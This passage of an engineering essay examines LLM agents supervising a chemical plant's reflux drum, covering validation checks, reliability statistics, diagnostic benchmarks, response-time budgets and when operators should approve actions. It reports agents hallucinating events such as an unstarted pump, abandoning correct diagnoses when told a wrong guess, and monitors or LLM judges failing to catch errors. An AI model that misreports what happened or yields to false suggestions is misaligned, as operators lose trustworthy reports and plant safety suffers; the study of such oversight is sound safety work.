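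A simulation can also contain the same error as the agent's plan. Suppose the drum's level sensor has frozen at 50% and the true level is 20%. The agent proposes running the distillate at 95 kmol/h for 40 minutes to make up lost production. The simulation starts from the same false reading and predicts an acceptable final level of 26%, but the real drum is empty after 34 minutes. Rerunning the simulation would give the same wrong answer, while a calculation based on the flow meters could reveal that the level reading is wrong.

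The risk of a shared error may grow if the simulator is a learned model. Gopali (2026) pairs an LLM that plans responses to cyberattacks with a pre-trained model that forecasts measurements over time, and uses the forecasts to test the plans. The two models differ, so one may well catch the other's errors. But engineers can't read the forecasting model's rules the way they can a limit of 100 kmol/h, and the model may be least accurate in conditions unlike its training data.

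Finally, an action can be valid but wrong for the situation. Suppose operators are draining the drum before maintenance. An agent that doesn't know this sees a falling level and proposes closing the distillate valve. The valve exists, the command is within limits, and the level recovers in simulation. Koelemij therefore wants the control system to verify that an action suits the current operating mode and that the data behind it are recent enough.

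*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes dividing this work among three checks. The first compares the plan with the user's intent and policies before execution, the second compares it with the current state of the world before and during execution, and the third enforces safety limits continuously. The paper's example is a robot in a care home, but the same division would suit the drum. The first check would stop the agent from closing the valve if someone had recorded the maintenance plan in machine-readable form. The second would matter if the operator took five minutes to approve a pump start, because by then the level would be 10 points higher than in the simulation.

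Checking a single action is easier than checking a long plan. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more in open-ended settings. Starting a standby pump is well within their range, but starting up a whole distillation column may not be.

### When a check blocks the agent

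In the designs by Vyas, Gill and their colleagues, the agents receive the reason for a rejection so that they can try again. This is sensible for the software, but it doesn't specify what the operator sees. If the screen doesn't show the rejection, the operator at 14:03 knows only that the drum is filling, and may assume that the agent is dealing with it when a check has just rejected its first proposal.

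Showing every rejection as an alarm would be no better, because most of them need no response from the operator. A line in the agent's own panel would be enough for the first one:

> 14:03. Agent's pump start blocked: 120 kmol/h requested, limit 100. Agent revising. Drum at 56%, high-level alarm in 12 minutes.

The operator can now see that nothing has happened yet and how long they can safely wait. When the agent runs out of retries, the operator needs to act, so that event should be an alarm with a written response, such as starting the standby pump by hand. The message should also show whether a fallback has taken over or the plant is running as before.

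Engineers need to review the rejections too, but over weeks rather than minutes. If one limit blocks the agent every few days, either the agent keeps making the same mistake or the limit is too tight. Somebody will eventually suggest relaxing it. Raising the pump's limit from 100 to 120 kmol/h would take seconds in the software and make the agent look more capable, but it wouldn't increase the pump's capacity. The change should therefore go through management of change like any other alteration to the plant.

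## Can an agent's reliability be known before the plant depends on it?

Before a safety trip goes into service, engineers can estimate how often it will fail when it is needed. Honeywell and Yokogawa have announced warning times and energy savings for their agents, but no estimated failure rates. Plant staff need to know how many of an agent's actions will be wrong, whether they approve each action, check them with software or trust them without checking.

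### How engineers rate a safety trip

The level sensor in the reflux drum's high-level trip can fail without anyone noticing, for instance by freezing at 50%. The failure becomes apparent only when the drum overfills and the trip does not act. Engineers therefore estimate the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it will not work when it is needed.

The estimate starts with a failure rate. Suppose that maintenance records cover 500 sensors of this type for ten years, and that technicians found 100 hidden failures in that time. The rate *λ* is then 100 failures in 5,000 sensor-years, or 0.02 a year. Once a year, technicians carry out a proof test, in which they raise the level or imitate a high signal and see whether the trip acts. A hidden failure can begin at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval *T* before somebody finds it. This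 gives

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{0.02 \times 1}{2} = 0.01$$

The sensor will fail on about one demand in 100. Testing it every six months would halve that probability. Engineers add the sensor's failure probability to those of the trip's logic and valve.

The calculation depends on assumptions so ordinary for a sensor that people rarely mention them. A sensor that passes its test will respond the same way a minute later. Engineers know how it can fail and test for those failures. The 500 sensors in the records worked in conditions much like the drum's.

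### Why a passed test means less for an agent

An LLM may answer the same question differently a minute later. Developers can reduce its built-in randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always choose its most probable answer. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) sent every question twice at temperature zero, because the company running a model can still return different answers to identical requests. An agent that diagnoses a particular upset correctly nine times in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test on that upset, but it will still get the diagnosis wrong one time in ten afterwards.

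Removing all randomness from the agent would make its test results repeatable but wouldn't make it reliable. An agent that always gives one answer when the level is 79.9% could give another at 80.1%, or when the operator words the question differently. Testing the same case a thousand times would not reveal this.

The ways an agent can fail are also harder to list. A level sensor can freeze, drift or lose its signal, and an engineer can write down the effect of each. An LLM can hallucinate, meaning it produces a plausible but false statement. It might report that the standby pump started at 14:05 when nobody had started it. No measurement goes out of range, and the false report looks like a true one.

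Software can catch some of these inventions. In two of the five validation set-ups that Vyas and Mercangöz compared, a program keeps a ledger of measurements, alarms and pump states, and the agent must cite entries from it to support each proposed action. The agent's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. This check would catch the invented pump start, but an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from genuine readings.

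The remaining difficulty is judging whether an agent's past failure records apply under new conditions. Engineers can judge this for a sensor because they know that heat and corrosion shorten its life. Nobody can say in advance whether a new feedstock or a renamed measurement will affect a learned model, which may also lose accuracy as the process drifts away from its training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that an AI can give improper advice. Those reports would start to build the kind of shared failure records that plants already have for sensors.

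### Little evidence from working plants

A long operating record could make up for some of this ignorance, but few agents have one. Henkel and colleagues searched four databases in September 2025, screened 2,341 records and kept 88 publications describing an actual application of an agent built on an LLM or a similar model. Of these, 66 (75.0%) were at the prototype or early validation stage, 8 (9.1%) offered deployment-oriented evidence, and the other 14 were at an earlier research stage. Only 19 of the 88 dealt with production and manufacturing control. The rest covered areas such as power grids, chip design and delivery fleets.

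The review also counted the limitations that these publications reported, 308 mentions in all. Three groups bear directly on reliability:

| Limitation | Mentions | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak generalisation | 44 | Tests only in simulation, on a narrow benchmark or at a single site |
| Hallucination and instability | 33 | Invented facts, different results from repeated runs, errors in numbers or logic |
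| Prompt sensitivity | 22 | Results that change with the wording, order or format of the instructions |

Henkel and colleagues warn that how often a problem is mentioned does not show how severe it is. A problem that few publications mention may still rule out an agent for a given plant. The counts also depend on what people looked for. At most 33 of the 88 publications mentioned hallucination or instability. Some of the systems in the other publications may have been stable, but a team that ran each test only once could not have noticed instability.

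The 9.1% may understate how many agents are in use, because companies have reasons to keep a working system confidential. Even if more are in use, engineers at other plants cannot use failure records they never see.

### Diagnosing faults at a simulated plant

Without records from real plants, researchers use simulated plants, most often the Tennessee Eastman process, which Alhazmi also used. It has 41 measurements and 11 variables that a controller can adjust. Researchers can introduce a fault, such as a lost feed or a sticking cooling-water valve, and compare a diagnosis with the known cause. At a real plant, the cause may stay in doubt even after the repair. In *FaultExplainer*, Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024) had already used an LLM to explain faults that statistical software had detected in this simulation.

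Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, tested ten LLMs as intermediaries between an operator and two diagnostic programs. One program was a single neural network, and the other combined several such networks, each trained on different data, and reported their votes. The operator asked which fault a sample showed. The LLM had to call the single network first and accept its answer if it gave one fault a probability of at least 95%. Otherwise, the LLM had to call the combined version and report the alternatives too.

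The test used 100 samples, half clear and half uncertain. An answer scored 1 if the LLM named the true fault as the main one, 0.5 if it mentioned it only as an alternative, and 0 otherwise. No model averaged more than about 0.83, even when it always followed the rule for choosing a program. Liang and Sin conclude that the diagnostic programs limit the score. On difficult faults, the single network was right 68.04% of the time and the combined version 73.67%. An LLM that faithfully reports the programs' findings hallucinates less but repeats their mistakes.

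The half marks make 0.83 hard to interpret. On 100 samples, a model could reach it by getting 83 right and 17 wrong, or by getting 66 right and listing the true fault as an alternative in the other 34. An operator with time to check several causes might do well with either model, but one who can try only a single remedy would much prefer the first.

Another LLM did part of the marking, a method called "LLM as a judge". It received the question, the answer, the programs the model had called and the true fault. It scored the diagnosis for accuracy and the written report from 1 to 5 for clarity and usefulness to an operator. A simple rule checked whether the model had called the right program. Liang and Sin accept that human judgement is generally the most reliable, but they consider it slow, costly and inconsistent for repeated tests.

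For accuracy this is a minor worry, because the judge only had to compare the answer with a known fault number. The usefulness score is much less convincing. In the one answer that Liang and Sin print in full, Gemini 2.5 Flash named fault 15 as the most likely, at around 30% probability, and fault 21 as an alternative, at 29.17%. The answer received half marks for accuracy, so fault 15 was wrong, yet the judge gave it 5 out of 5 for usefulness. The report deserved credit for stating that the diagnosis was uncertain, but no operators took part, so the study does not show whether it would have helped them.

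An LLM judge may do worse when it does not have the right answer. Vyas and Mercangöz used a second call to the same model to review each action that an agent proposed, in 20 fault scenarios on their simulated plant. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 15 scenarios with the judge and in 13 without validation. With GPT-5 nano under one of their two protocols, it stopped in 11 with the judge and 9 without. They ran each case only once, so a difference of two stops could easily be chance, but neither comparison shows that the judge helped.

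### The same plant with 2026 models

Liang and Sin tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the scores no longer show what LLMs can do. However, any model that only passes on what the diagnostic programs find would still do no better than those programs. Kim's test, published in October 2026, used seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also let the models read the process data directly.

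Kim used 150 simulated runs, 25 each of normal operation and five faults. Each model received a description of the plant, a list of the six possibilities and a numerical summary of how far each of the 52 variables was from normal. It diagnosed each run twice from identical requests, then a third time after receiving the conclusion of a specialist program, a conventional statistical classifier that Kim had trained on 300 other runs.

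| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| LLM alone, average of seven models | 64.67% |
| LLM told the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Either the LLM alone or the specialist | 92.76% |

Guessing would have scored about 17%, so the models clearly extracted some information from the numbers. Their scores ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 83% for Claude Opus 5.5, which matched the specialist. The last row shows the score that would result from always picking the right source when the two disagree.

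The LLMs were poor at choosing between their own answers and the specialist's. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the LLM's first answer was wrong, and the LLM still gave a wrong answer in 140 of them. In 99 cases the LLM was right at first and the specialist was wrong, and the LLM gave up its right answer in 15. Telling the LLMs to weigh both sources and not defer to either reduced the number of right answers they gave up from 15 to 6, but raised the number of cases where they stayed wrong from 140 to 161. Adding an average one of these LLMs to a working diagnostic program would have made a plant's diagnoses worse, even though the program improved the LLM's own answers.

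Two of the models also behaved in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's valid corrections, but kept only a quarter of its right answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of 15 valid corrections and kept all 15 of its right answers. An operator who had learned when to distrust one model would have to learn again if the plant switched to the other.

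The comparison puts the LLMs at some disadvantage. The specialist had trained on 50 examples of each condition, while the LLMs had seen no labelled examples of the faults. Few plants have recorded the same fault 50 times. Kim's instructions also described the specialist's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the models to give it less weight. The main test used a low setting for reasoning effort. When Kim raised it for four of the models, their unaided accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points, but their accuracy with the specialist's help rose by only 2.2, a gain that could be due to chance. Kim chose the specialist partly because it made enough errors to study, so the gap between 83% and 93% may be unusually wide.

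In another experiment, which matters more for the HMI, Kim had the models diagnose bearing faults from a summary of the bearings' vibration, then added a sentence saying that an engineer who had inspected the equipment suspected a different, incorrect fault. On average across the seven models, the added sentence overturned 34% of the correct diagnoses, after allowing for answers that changed when the same question was repeated. When the summary explained which vibration frequencies each kind of damage produces, the figure fell to 9.5%. The experiment was small, with 14 to 36 diagnoses per model.

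If an operator at the drum types "Has the distillate pump stopped again?", the agent may therefore answer yes when the actual problem is a stuck valve. Reliability tests need to include questions that contain a wrong guess, because operators under pressure will ask them.

### How many clean trials are enough?

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to test an AI on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic systems that are not in production, and to move it to production only after "sufficient testing". They don't say how much testing is sufficient, but a plant can calculate this statistically if it first decides what failure rate it can accept.

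Suppose an agent goes through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 6% |
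| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These trial counts are only illustrative. Showing that an agent matches the level sensor's PFD of 0.01 would take 299 trials without a failure, and a single failure in 300 would raise the upper bound on its failure rate to about 1.6%. The five events forecast at Port Arthur would be compatible with an agent that fails almost half the time, even if they had been five independent trials with no failure. The best model in the test of 50 typed commands made one error, which gives a bound of about 9%.

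Independence is the hard condition to meet. GPT-4.1 mini handled all 50 fault runs on the simulated mixing module, which suggests an upper bound of 6% on its failure rate. But those were ten runs each of five kinds of fault, so they are good evidence about those five. For other kinds of fault, the evidence is closer to five trials than to 50, and the bound is closer to 45%.

Real upsets would give more varied trials, but if a plant has one a week, collecting 300 takes almost six years, and the result applies only to the version of the agent that went through them. A simulator can produce 300 in an afternoon. However, engineers have to make them differ in ways that matter, with several faults at once, misleading sensors and unusual operating modes, and they can only simulate what they have thought of.

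A plant can reduce the reliability it needs from the agent by relying on it less. If independent checks stop most bad proposals and a separate trip keeps the process from passing the dangerous limit, the agent's failure rate does not have to be as low as a safety function's. Testing then has to cover the checks as well as the agent, for the reasons Schall's experiments showed.

### When most warnings are false

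An agent that monitors the process makes far more decisions than one that waits for an upset, and most of them concern a healthy plant. In the earlier example, an hourly check on the drum had a 1% false-positive rate, yet only 9% of its warnings were true. More frequent checks would lower that share.

Assume, again only for illustration, that an agent checks every five minutes, or 288 times a day. One real event occurs in ten days, lasting for a single check, and the agent has a 90% chance of detecting it. At the other 2,879 checks it gives a false warning 1% of the time. The share of warnings that are real is

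$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 2879} = \frac{0.9}{29.7} \approx 3\%$$

The operator gets about three false warnings a day, which is tolerable for one drum. If the agent watched 50 pieces of equipment with the same rate of false warnings for each, it would produce about one every ten minutes, which alone would use up the whole alarm load classed as very likely to be acceptable in EEMUA 191.

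For half the warnings to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03%, or one check in 3,200. A plant can test for this fairly quickly because it runs normally most of the time. By the formula above, about 9,600 checks without a false warning would be enough, and the agent makes that many in 33 days. In practice the test would take longer, because checks five minutes apart are often based on the same odd reading and so are not independent.

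Measuring the 90% detection rate takes much longer. Catching 29 real events without a miss would be enough to show that the agent misses fewer than one in ten, but at one event every ten days this would take about 290 days. So a plant can learn within weeks whether an agent gives too many false alarms and still know very little about whether it will detect a real event, because an agent that never gave a warning would also pass the false-alarm test.

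Requiring several warnings in a row is a common way to reduce false alarms. Vyas and Mercangöz's monitoring software, which uses ordinary statistics, not an LLM, sets each limit so that no more than about 1% of its training data exceed it. It confirms a fault only after three consecutive readings over a limit. If the readings were independent, this rule would cut the false alarm rate from one in 100 to one in a million. In four tests, neither of the software's two measures crossed its limit before the fault began. The software confirmed three of the faults within two minutes but took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradually failing valve. With checks five minutes apart, three in a row would take at least ten minutes, which is all the time the operator has after the drum's high-level alarm.

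### Operators are unreliable too

Plant owners can reasonably object that nobody asks an operator for 299 faultless trials. Operators miss alarms, misdiagnose problems and open the wrong valve, and the alarms themselves sound for no reason or fail to sound. Safety engineers already allow for this when they count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. They commonly assume that the response fails one time in ten, provided the alarm is clear and leaves enough time to act. For an agent that took over the same response, 29 faultless, independent trials could support the same assumption.

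The objection is strong for a well-defined task such as starting a standby pump. A developer can also test an agent on thousands of simulated upsets, far more than any operator would complete. For harder tasks, the comparison requires measurements of people and agents doing the same work, and few exist. *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis for CNC Through the Integration of Large Language Models* reports that an LLM system diagnosed faults in computer-controlled machine tools more accurately than engineers with two years' experience. However, the system's developers built the test set themselves, and diagnosing a machine tool differs from controlling a process as it changes.

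In Vyas and Mercangöz's baseline, with no agent and nobody intervening as faults developed, the simulated plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With validated agents, three of the four models they tried reduced this to between 5 and 8. The baseline is a good one for an unattended plant, but an experienced operator would have prevented some of the 18 stops, perhaps most, so the results do not show that an agent does better than a staffed control room.

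Twenty scenarios are also too few to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. Even if they were a random sample of the situations a plant faces, 5 stops in 20 would be compatible with a true stop rate anywhere from 9% to 49%. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that one run of each case does not establish statistical reliability. They also found four scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, in which none of the single actions they examined could have saved the plant. Counting those four against an agent or an operator would confuse the plant's limits with their performance.

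Their simulator is open to other researchers and suggests how a fair comparison could work. Operators with different amounts of experience would face the same upsets as the agent in real time, with the same information and authority. Some would have only their usual displays and alarms, and others would also have the agent's advice. The trials would include long quiet periods to catch false warnings and needless interventions. For each arrangement, the researchers would count missed faults, wrong actions and plant stops, giving more weight to errors that could injure someone than to those that waste steam.

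The operator and agent need to be tested together, because they may perform worse together than the better of the two would alone. This happened with the LLMs and the specialist in Kim's test. Kim also cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially at making decisions.

Two agents with the same average failure rate can also pose different risks. If five crews each mishandle one upset in ten, they will probably mishandle different ones, and the next shift may spot what the last one missed. If one model advises all five crews and always misreads a particular fault, every crew gets the same wrong advice, as does every other plant that bought the model. A fair comparison would therefore record which upsets were mishandled, as well as how many.

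## Is there enough time for the agent to answer and the operator to check?

A correct diagnosis is useless if it arrives after the reflux drum has overflowed. Plants therefore have to test response time separately from reliability, and the test has to include the operator and the process as well as the agent.

### Four times in one budget

After an alarm, the agent needs time to produce its advice, and the operator needs time to understand it and check it against the plant. Carrying out the action takes time too, and so does the process, which responds with a lag. If these steps follow one another, the action works only if

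$$t_{\text{agent}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{lag}} \le t_{\text{available}}$$

The right-hand side is the available response time in the alarm record, which is 10 minutes for the drum after its distillate pump stops. The other times below are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent answers | 1 min | 1 min |
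| Operator checks the advice | 4 min | 4 min |
| Operator makes a fresh diagnosis | – | 3 min |
| Operator starts the standby pump | 1 min | 1 min |
| Level stops rising | 3 min | 3 min |
| **Total** | **9 min** | **12 min** |

If the advice is right, the level stops at 98%. If it is wrong and the operator rejects it, the drum overflows two minutes before the remedy takes effect, even though the operator caught the error.

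The pump's action and lag take four minutes and must start by minute 6, so a fresh diagnosis must begin by minute 3. The advice arrives at minute 1, so the operator has two minutes, not four, to reject it safely. An HMI could show that deadline beside the advice.

The agent saves time only if waiting for its answer and checking it takes less time than diagnosing the fault unaided. Here, waiting and checking take five minutes, and an experienced operator might spot a stopped pump in two. The agent is more likely to save time on faults that take people a long time to trace. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant at two gas power plants that helps engineers find out why a turbine tripped. Tracing the signal back through the control logic by hand can take hours, so even a ten-minute answer would be quick by comparison.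 The turbine has also already stopped, so the engineers don't have to find the cause before the process gets worse.

### An LLM against a PID controller

Vyas and Mercangöz tested whether an LLM could keep up with a physical process in the second case study of their 2025 paper. LLM agents had to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a setpoint while a fan blew on one of them to imitate a fault. One agent proposed a power for each heater. Other agents checked that the average would move towards the setpoint and that each power was between 0 and 0.3 watts, and sent back proposals that failed. The agents planned to apply each pair of powers for 30 seconds.

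The comparison was a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds one term to the proportional-integral controller on the drum:

$$u = u_0 + K_c\left(e + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int e\,dt + \tau_D\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

For a heater, *u* is the power and *e* is how far the temperature is below its setpoint. The last term depends on how fast *e* is changing, so the controller reduces the power as the temperature approaches the setpoint. The calculation takes a few multiplications and additions, so an ordinary controller can repeat it many times a second.

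| Heaters | Controller | Average error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | PID | 0.76 |
| Real | GPT-3.5 | 1.03 |
| Simulated | PID | 0.21 |
| Simulated | GPT-3.5 | 0.62 |
| Simulated | GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| Simulated | GPT-4o mini | 1.29 |
| Simulated | Llama 3.2 | 1.88 |
| Simulated | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 2.12 |

Vyas and Mercangöz call the LLM's performance similar to PID's. This is fair for the real heaters, where the LLM's error was about a third larger, but in simulation even the best LLM had three times PID's error. All these models are now old, and newer ones may control better.

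The delays were long for a control loop. On the real heaters, 53 answers took 34 seconds on average, ranging from 11 to 73 seconds. On the simulated heaters, 148 answers averaged 12 seconds, but the slowest took 93 seconds. The team paused the simulation for a fixed 30-second planning interval to allow for these delays, which is impossible with a real plant.

Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the slower answers on the real heaters mainly to temperatures changing while the agents worked. The heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperatures no longer matched what the agents expected. This conflicting information led to more retries, which further delayed the answers.

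The LLM's larger error in the paused simulation suggests that it had weaknesses besides slowness. In one example, it predicted a temperature 0.1 degrees too high after three seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after thirty. A slow agent has to predict further ahead to choose suitable actions, so errors that grow over time affect it more. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID remains the best choice for loops that cannot tolerate delay, and they see LLMs mainly in supervisory or advisory roles.

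### Why the average delay is not enough

The drum leaves much more time to respond than a fast control loop does. When the advice is right, the time budget has a minute to spare, so any answer within two minutes is soon enough. Even the 93-second answer would have met that limit.

An average answer time of one minute does not guarantee that every answer arrives in time. An agent that takes 40 seconds nine times out of ten and four minutes the tenth time also averages one minute. With that agent, one upset in ten needs 12 minutes and the drum overflows, even though the advice is correct. The plant therefore needs to know how often an answer takes more than two minutes.

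The agent may also be slowest when the operator needs more time to check its answer. In Vyas and Mercangöz's first case study, where LLMs planned paths through lists of states, Llama's average planning time ranged from 4 seconds on one of the small problems to 37 seconds on the largest, partly because it needed more retries. A fault that confuses the agent is likely to take the operator longer to check as well.

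Timing only the model also understates the delay. In the tests in *From Detection to Action*, a single model call took two to three seconds, but whole runs averaged 33 to 52 seconds. Retrieving plant data, simulating the remedy, validating it and retrying took up much of the difference. The paper describes these times as acceptable for batch processes and slow supervisory control, but not for processes with hard real-time limits. An operator should therefore ask a supplier for the time from alarm to validated advice.

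### Newer measurements

Several teams have since tested models on local computers, which avoids the delay of contacting a distant server. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to control a simulated heating system. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in chargers. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) reports response times for models that advise a driver, and *LiteVLA-Edge* (2026) presents a small model that turns camera images into robot movements.

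| System | What the time covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, simulated heating | Average decision, including retries | 3.84 s |
| GPT-4o, same task | Average decision, including retries | 4.50 s |
| DeepSeek-V3, same task | Average decision, including retries | 6.28 s |
| Charger agent | Retrieval, start of the answer and choice of action | Median 67 ms; 99% within 187 ms |
| Driving coach, largest model | Slowest of 300 answers | 613 ms |
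| Robot model | All of 300 runs | 150.4 to 151.0 ms |

The robot model's delay varied by less than a millisecond, so a learned model can have consistent response times. It helped that the model was very small, took a short input and ran on a graphics processor. However, it produces movements, not a diagnosis that an operator can check.

The charger agent's 67 milliseconds also excludes the time needed to write most of what an operator would read. The agent can choose a fault category as soon as its answer begins, but it writes the diagnosis at about 38 tokens, or word fragments, a second, so a 150-token explanation would take another four seconds. That delay is trivial at the drum, where reading the explanation would take longer than generating it.

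For the driving coach, the team used the slowest of 300 answers as the deadline for later ones. The formula used for 300 trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of later answers will be slower, as long as conditions stay the same. An agent that answers once a minute could still miss such a deadline about 14 times a day. Conditions do change. In *ARID* (2026), which tests a language model for maintenance records on a small industrial-type computer, loading part of the model from disk added 1.5 seconds to the median delay and made delays more variable. The *ARID* team therefore keeps the model in memory and does not claim a guaranteed worst case.

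Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how much their model's delay varies on embedded hardware. It is also unclear why the heating system should wait for a language model at all. The validator checks the model's answer against the correct action, which it works out from a short table of rules, so the program has the correct action before the model gives it.

Fu and Gabriel also found that giving the LLM less to do made their power-plant assistant faster and more predictable. In an early version, the LLM planned a series of searches through the control logic. They replaced this planning with fixed search routines, leaving the LLM to interpret some of the questions and explain the results. On 40 test questions, the median delay fell by two-thirds, and repeated runs retrieved identical data.

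These delays are hard to compare because each team times different work on different hardware. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, finds no standard benchmark. None of the measurements above comes from an agent handling an upset in a working plant. None includes an operator's check either, so the operator's four minutes in the drum's budget are more uncertain than the agent's one minute.

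### A control cycle cannot wait

An ordinary controller repeats a fixed cycle, perhaps twice a second for the drum's controller. According to Fu and Gabriel, a gas turbine controller typically repeats its cycle every few tens of milliseconds. If a new command is late, the valve stays where it was while the process keeps changing. If the agent took 34 seconds to answer, the drum's valve would stay in its old position for 68 cycles.

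A distant server may be too slow even if its model answers instantly. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026) reports that industrial control loops typically need a response within 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a round trip to the cloud takes 150 to 500 milliseconds.

Sending commands at irregular intervals causes a further problem because the effect of a command depends on how long it lasts. Drawing an extra 36.6 kmol/h from the drum lowers the level by one point if the next command comes after a minute, but by five points if it comes after five minutes. An engineer can tune a controller for either interval, but not for an interval that changes unpredictably.

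Delay can have little visible effect until it passes a threshold. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026), robots completed about 88% of their tasks when decisions took up to five times the shortest delay, but only 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty. In a simulation from the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter LLM shared a processor with a periodic control task. The control task missed 74% of its deadlines because the LLM's long calculations occupied the processor, and faster memory reduced this only to 72%. An agent that shares hardware with a conventional controller can therefore delay that controller too.

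*Mobile Embodied Agent Network (MEAN)* (2026) recommends switching immediately to another source of commands when the model misses the control cycle. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a study of computing tasks for autonomous vehicles, found that LLM calls took 3.0 seconds on average and that 95% finished within 4.3 seconds. Its design falls back on the last settings the LLM supplied or on a default rule.

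At the drum, the simplest arrangement is for the level controller to keep moving the valve while the agent changes only the controller's setpoint. If the agent is late, the controller continues with the old setpoint. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) moves the language model further from the valve by having it recommend the controller's tuning parameters. If a recommendation is late, the loop keeps running on its previous tuning.

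Reinforcement-learning controllers have much less trouble with the cycle because they already run at a fixed interval. With them, it is mostly the operator who lacks time.

### An approval can go out of date

An answer that arrives late can also do harm. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes restarting a conveyor. While the proposal waits for confirmation, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still correctly written, but it would now start the conveyor while someone is working on it.

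To remedy this, D'Agati and colleagues attach conditions to each proposal that state how long it remains valid and what it assumes about the plant. Software checks these conditions again just before releasing the command. In their experiments, a check on a copy of the plant's data still missed some pauses, because an operator could pause the line just after the check. Only a check inside the controller that held the line's actual state closed this gap. The extra checks need not take much of the operator's time, since one core of a small embedded board validated about 150 proposals a second. The tests used software controllers, and D'Agati and colleagues do not claim that the tests certify safety.

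Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimated how long an approval lasts by dividing the distance to a limit by the recent rate of change. If a pump start at the drum is acceptable only below 80%, and the level is at 60% and rising by 2 points a minute, the approval lasts

$$\frac{80 - 60}{2} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

They tested a version of this rule on five simulated computing systems, not process plants. After eight simulation steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals had become wrong. Rejecting approvals once their estimated time had passed cut this to between 0 and 1.8%. The rule can fail if conditions change suddenly, and at the drum it would not detect that a technician had locked out the standby pump. D'Agati and colleagues' method would detect the lockout, provided the proposal listed the pump's availability as a condition.

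### Approve first, or tell the operator afterwards?

Requiring approval takes four of the drum's ten minutes. Without it, the agent's pump start would take effect after five minutes instead of nine, but nobody would have checked whether starting the pump was right. If it was wrong, the mistake could grow unnoticed and the plant could lose time later.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about mistakes that go unnoticed. They urge more caution with active systems, which directly influence control, than with passive ones, whose recommendations people can review through existing procedures. They also advise keeping a person in the loop. That person can catch a wrong command but can't make a slow agent faster, so the agencies also tell plants to test an AI's delays, as they would for any other new system.

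When an agent acts without approval, the seriousness of a mistake depends on whether the operator can notice and undo it in time. Suppose the agent misreads the drum level and shuts the distillate valve when the drum is 50% full. The level rises by 2 points a minute, so the drum overflows after 25 minutes. If the agent reports the action immediately, the operator can take four minutes to check and one to reopen the valve, and the level can take three to respond, which leaves 17 minutes to spare. Without a report, the operator may not learn of the problem until the 80% alarm, 15 minutes after the valve shuts. Immediate reporting makes the unapproved action tolerable here because the drum fills slowly and the operator can reopen the valve.

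Suppliers reply that agents can allow enough time for approval by warning earlier, and the reported averages in Honeywell's pilots are 5 to 12 minutes. As calculated earlier, a correct warning five minutes before the drum's alarm leaves 15 minutes. Accepted advice would then take effect at 88%, and an operator who rejected the advice would still have time for their own remedy, which would take effect at 94%.

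This works well for disturbances that build up slowly and show early signs, such as a falling steam supply, but it does not help when a motor trips without warning. False warnings also take time to check. If an agent watching 50 pieces of equipment gave one false warning every ten minutes, as in the earlier example, and each took four minutes to check, the checks would take up 40% of an operator's time.

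The choice therefore depends on the speed of the process and on whether people can reverse the action:

| Process becomes dangerous within | Action is easy to reverse | Action is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Conventional automatic control | Safety trip or automatic sequence that engineers prepared in advance |
| Minutes | Agent acts within fixed limits and notifies the operator at once | Operator approves first |
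| Hours | Agent makes small corrections and reports them | Operator approves first |

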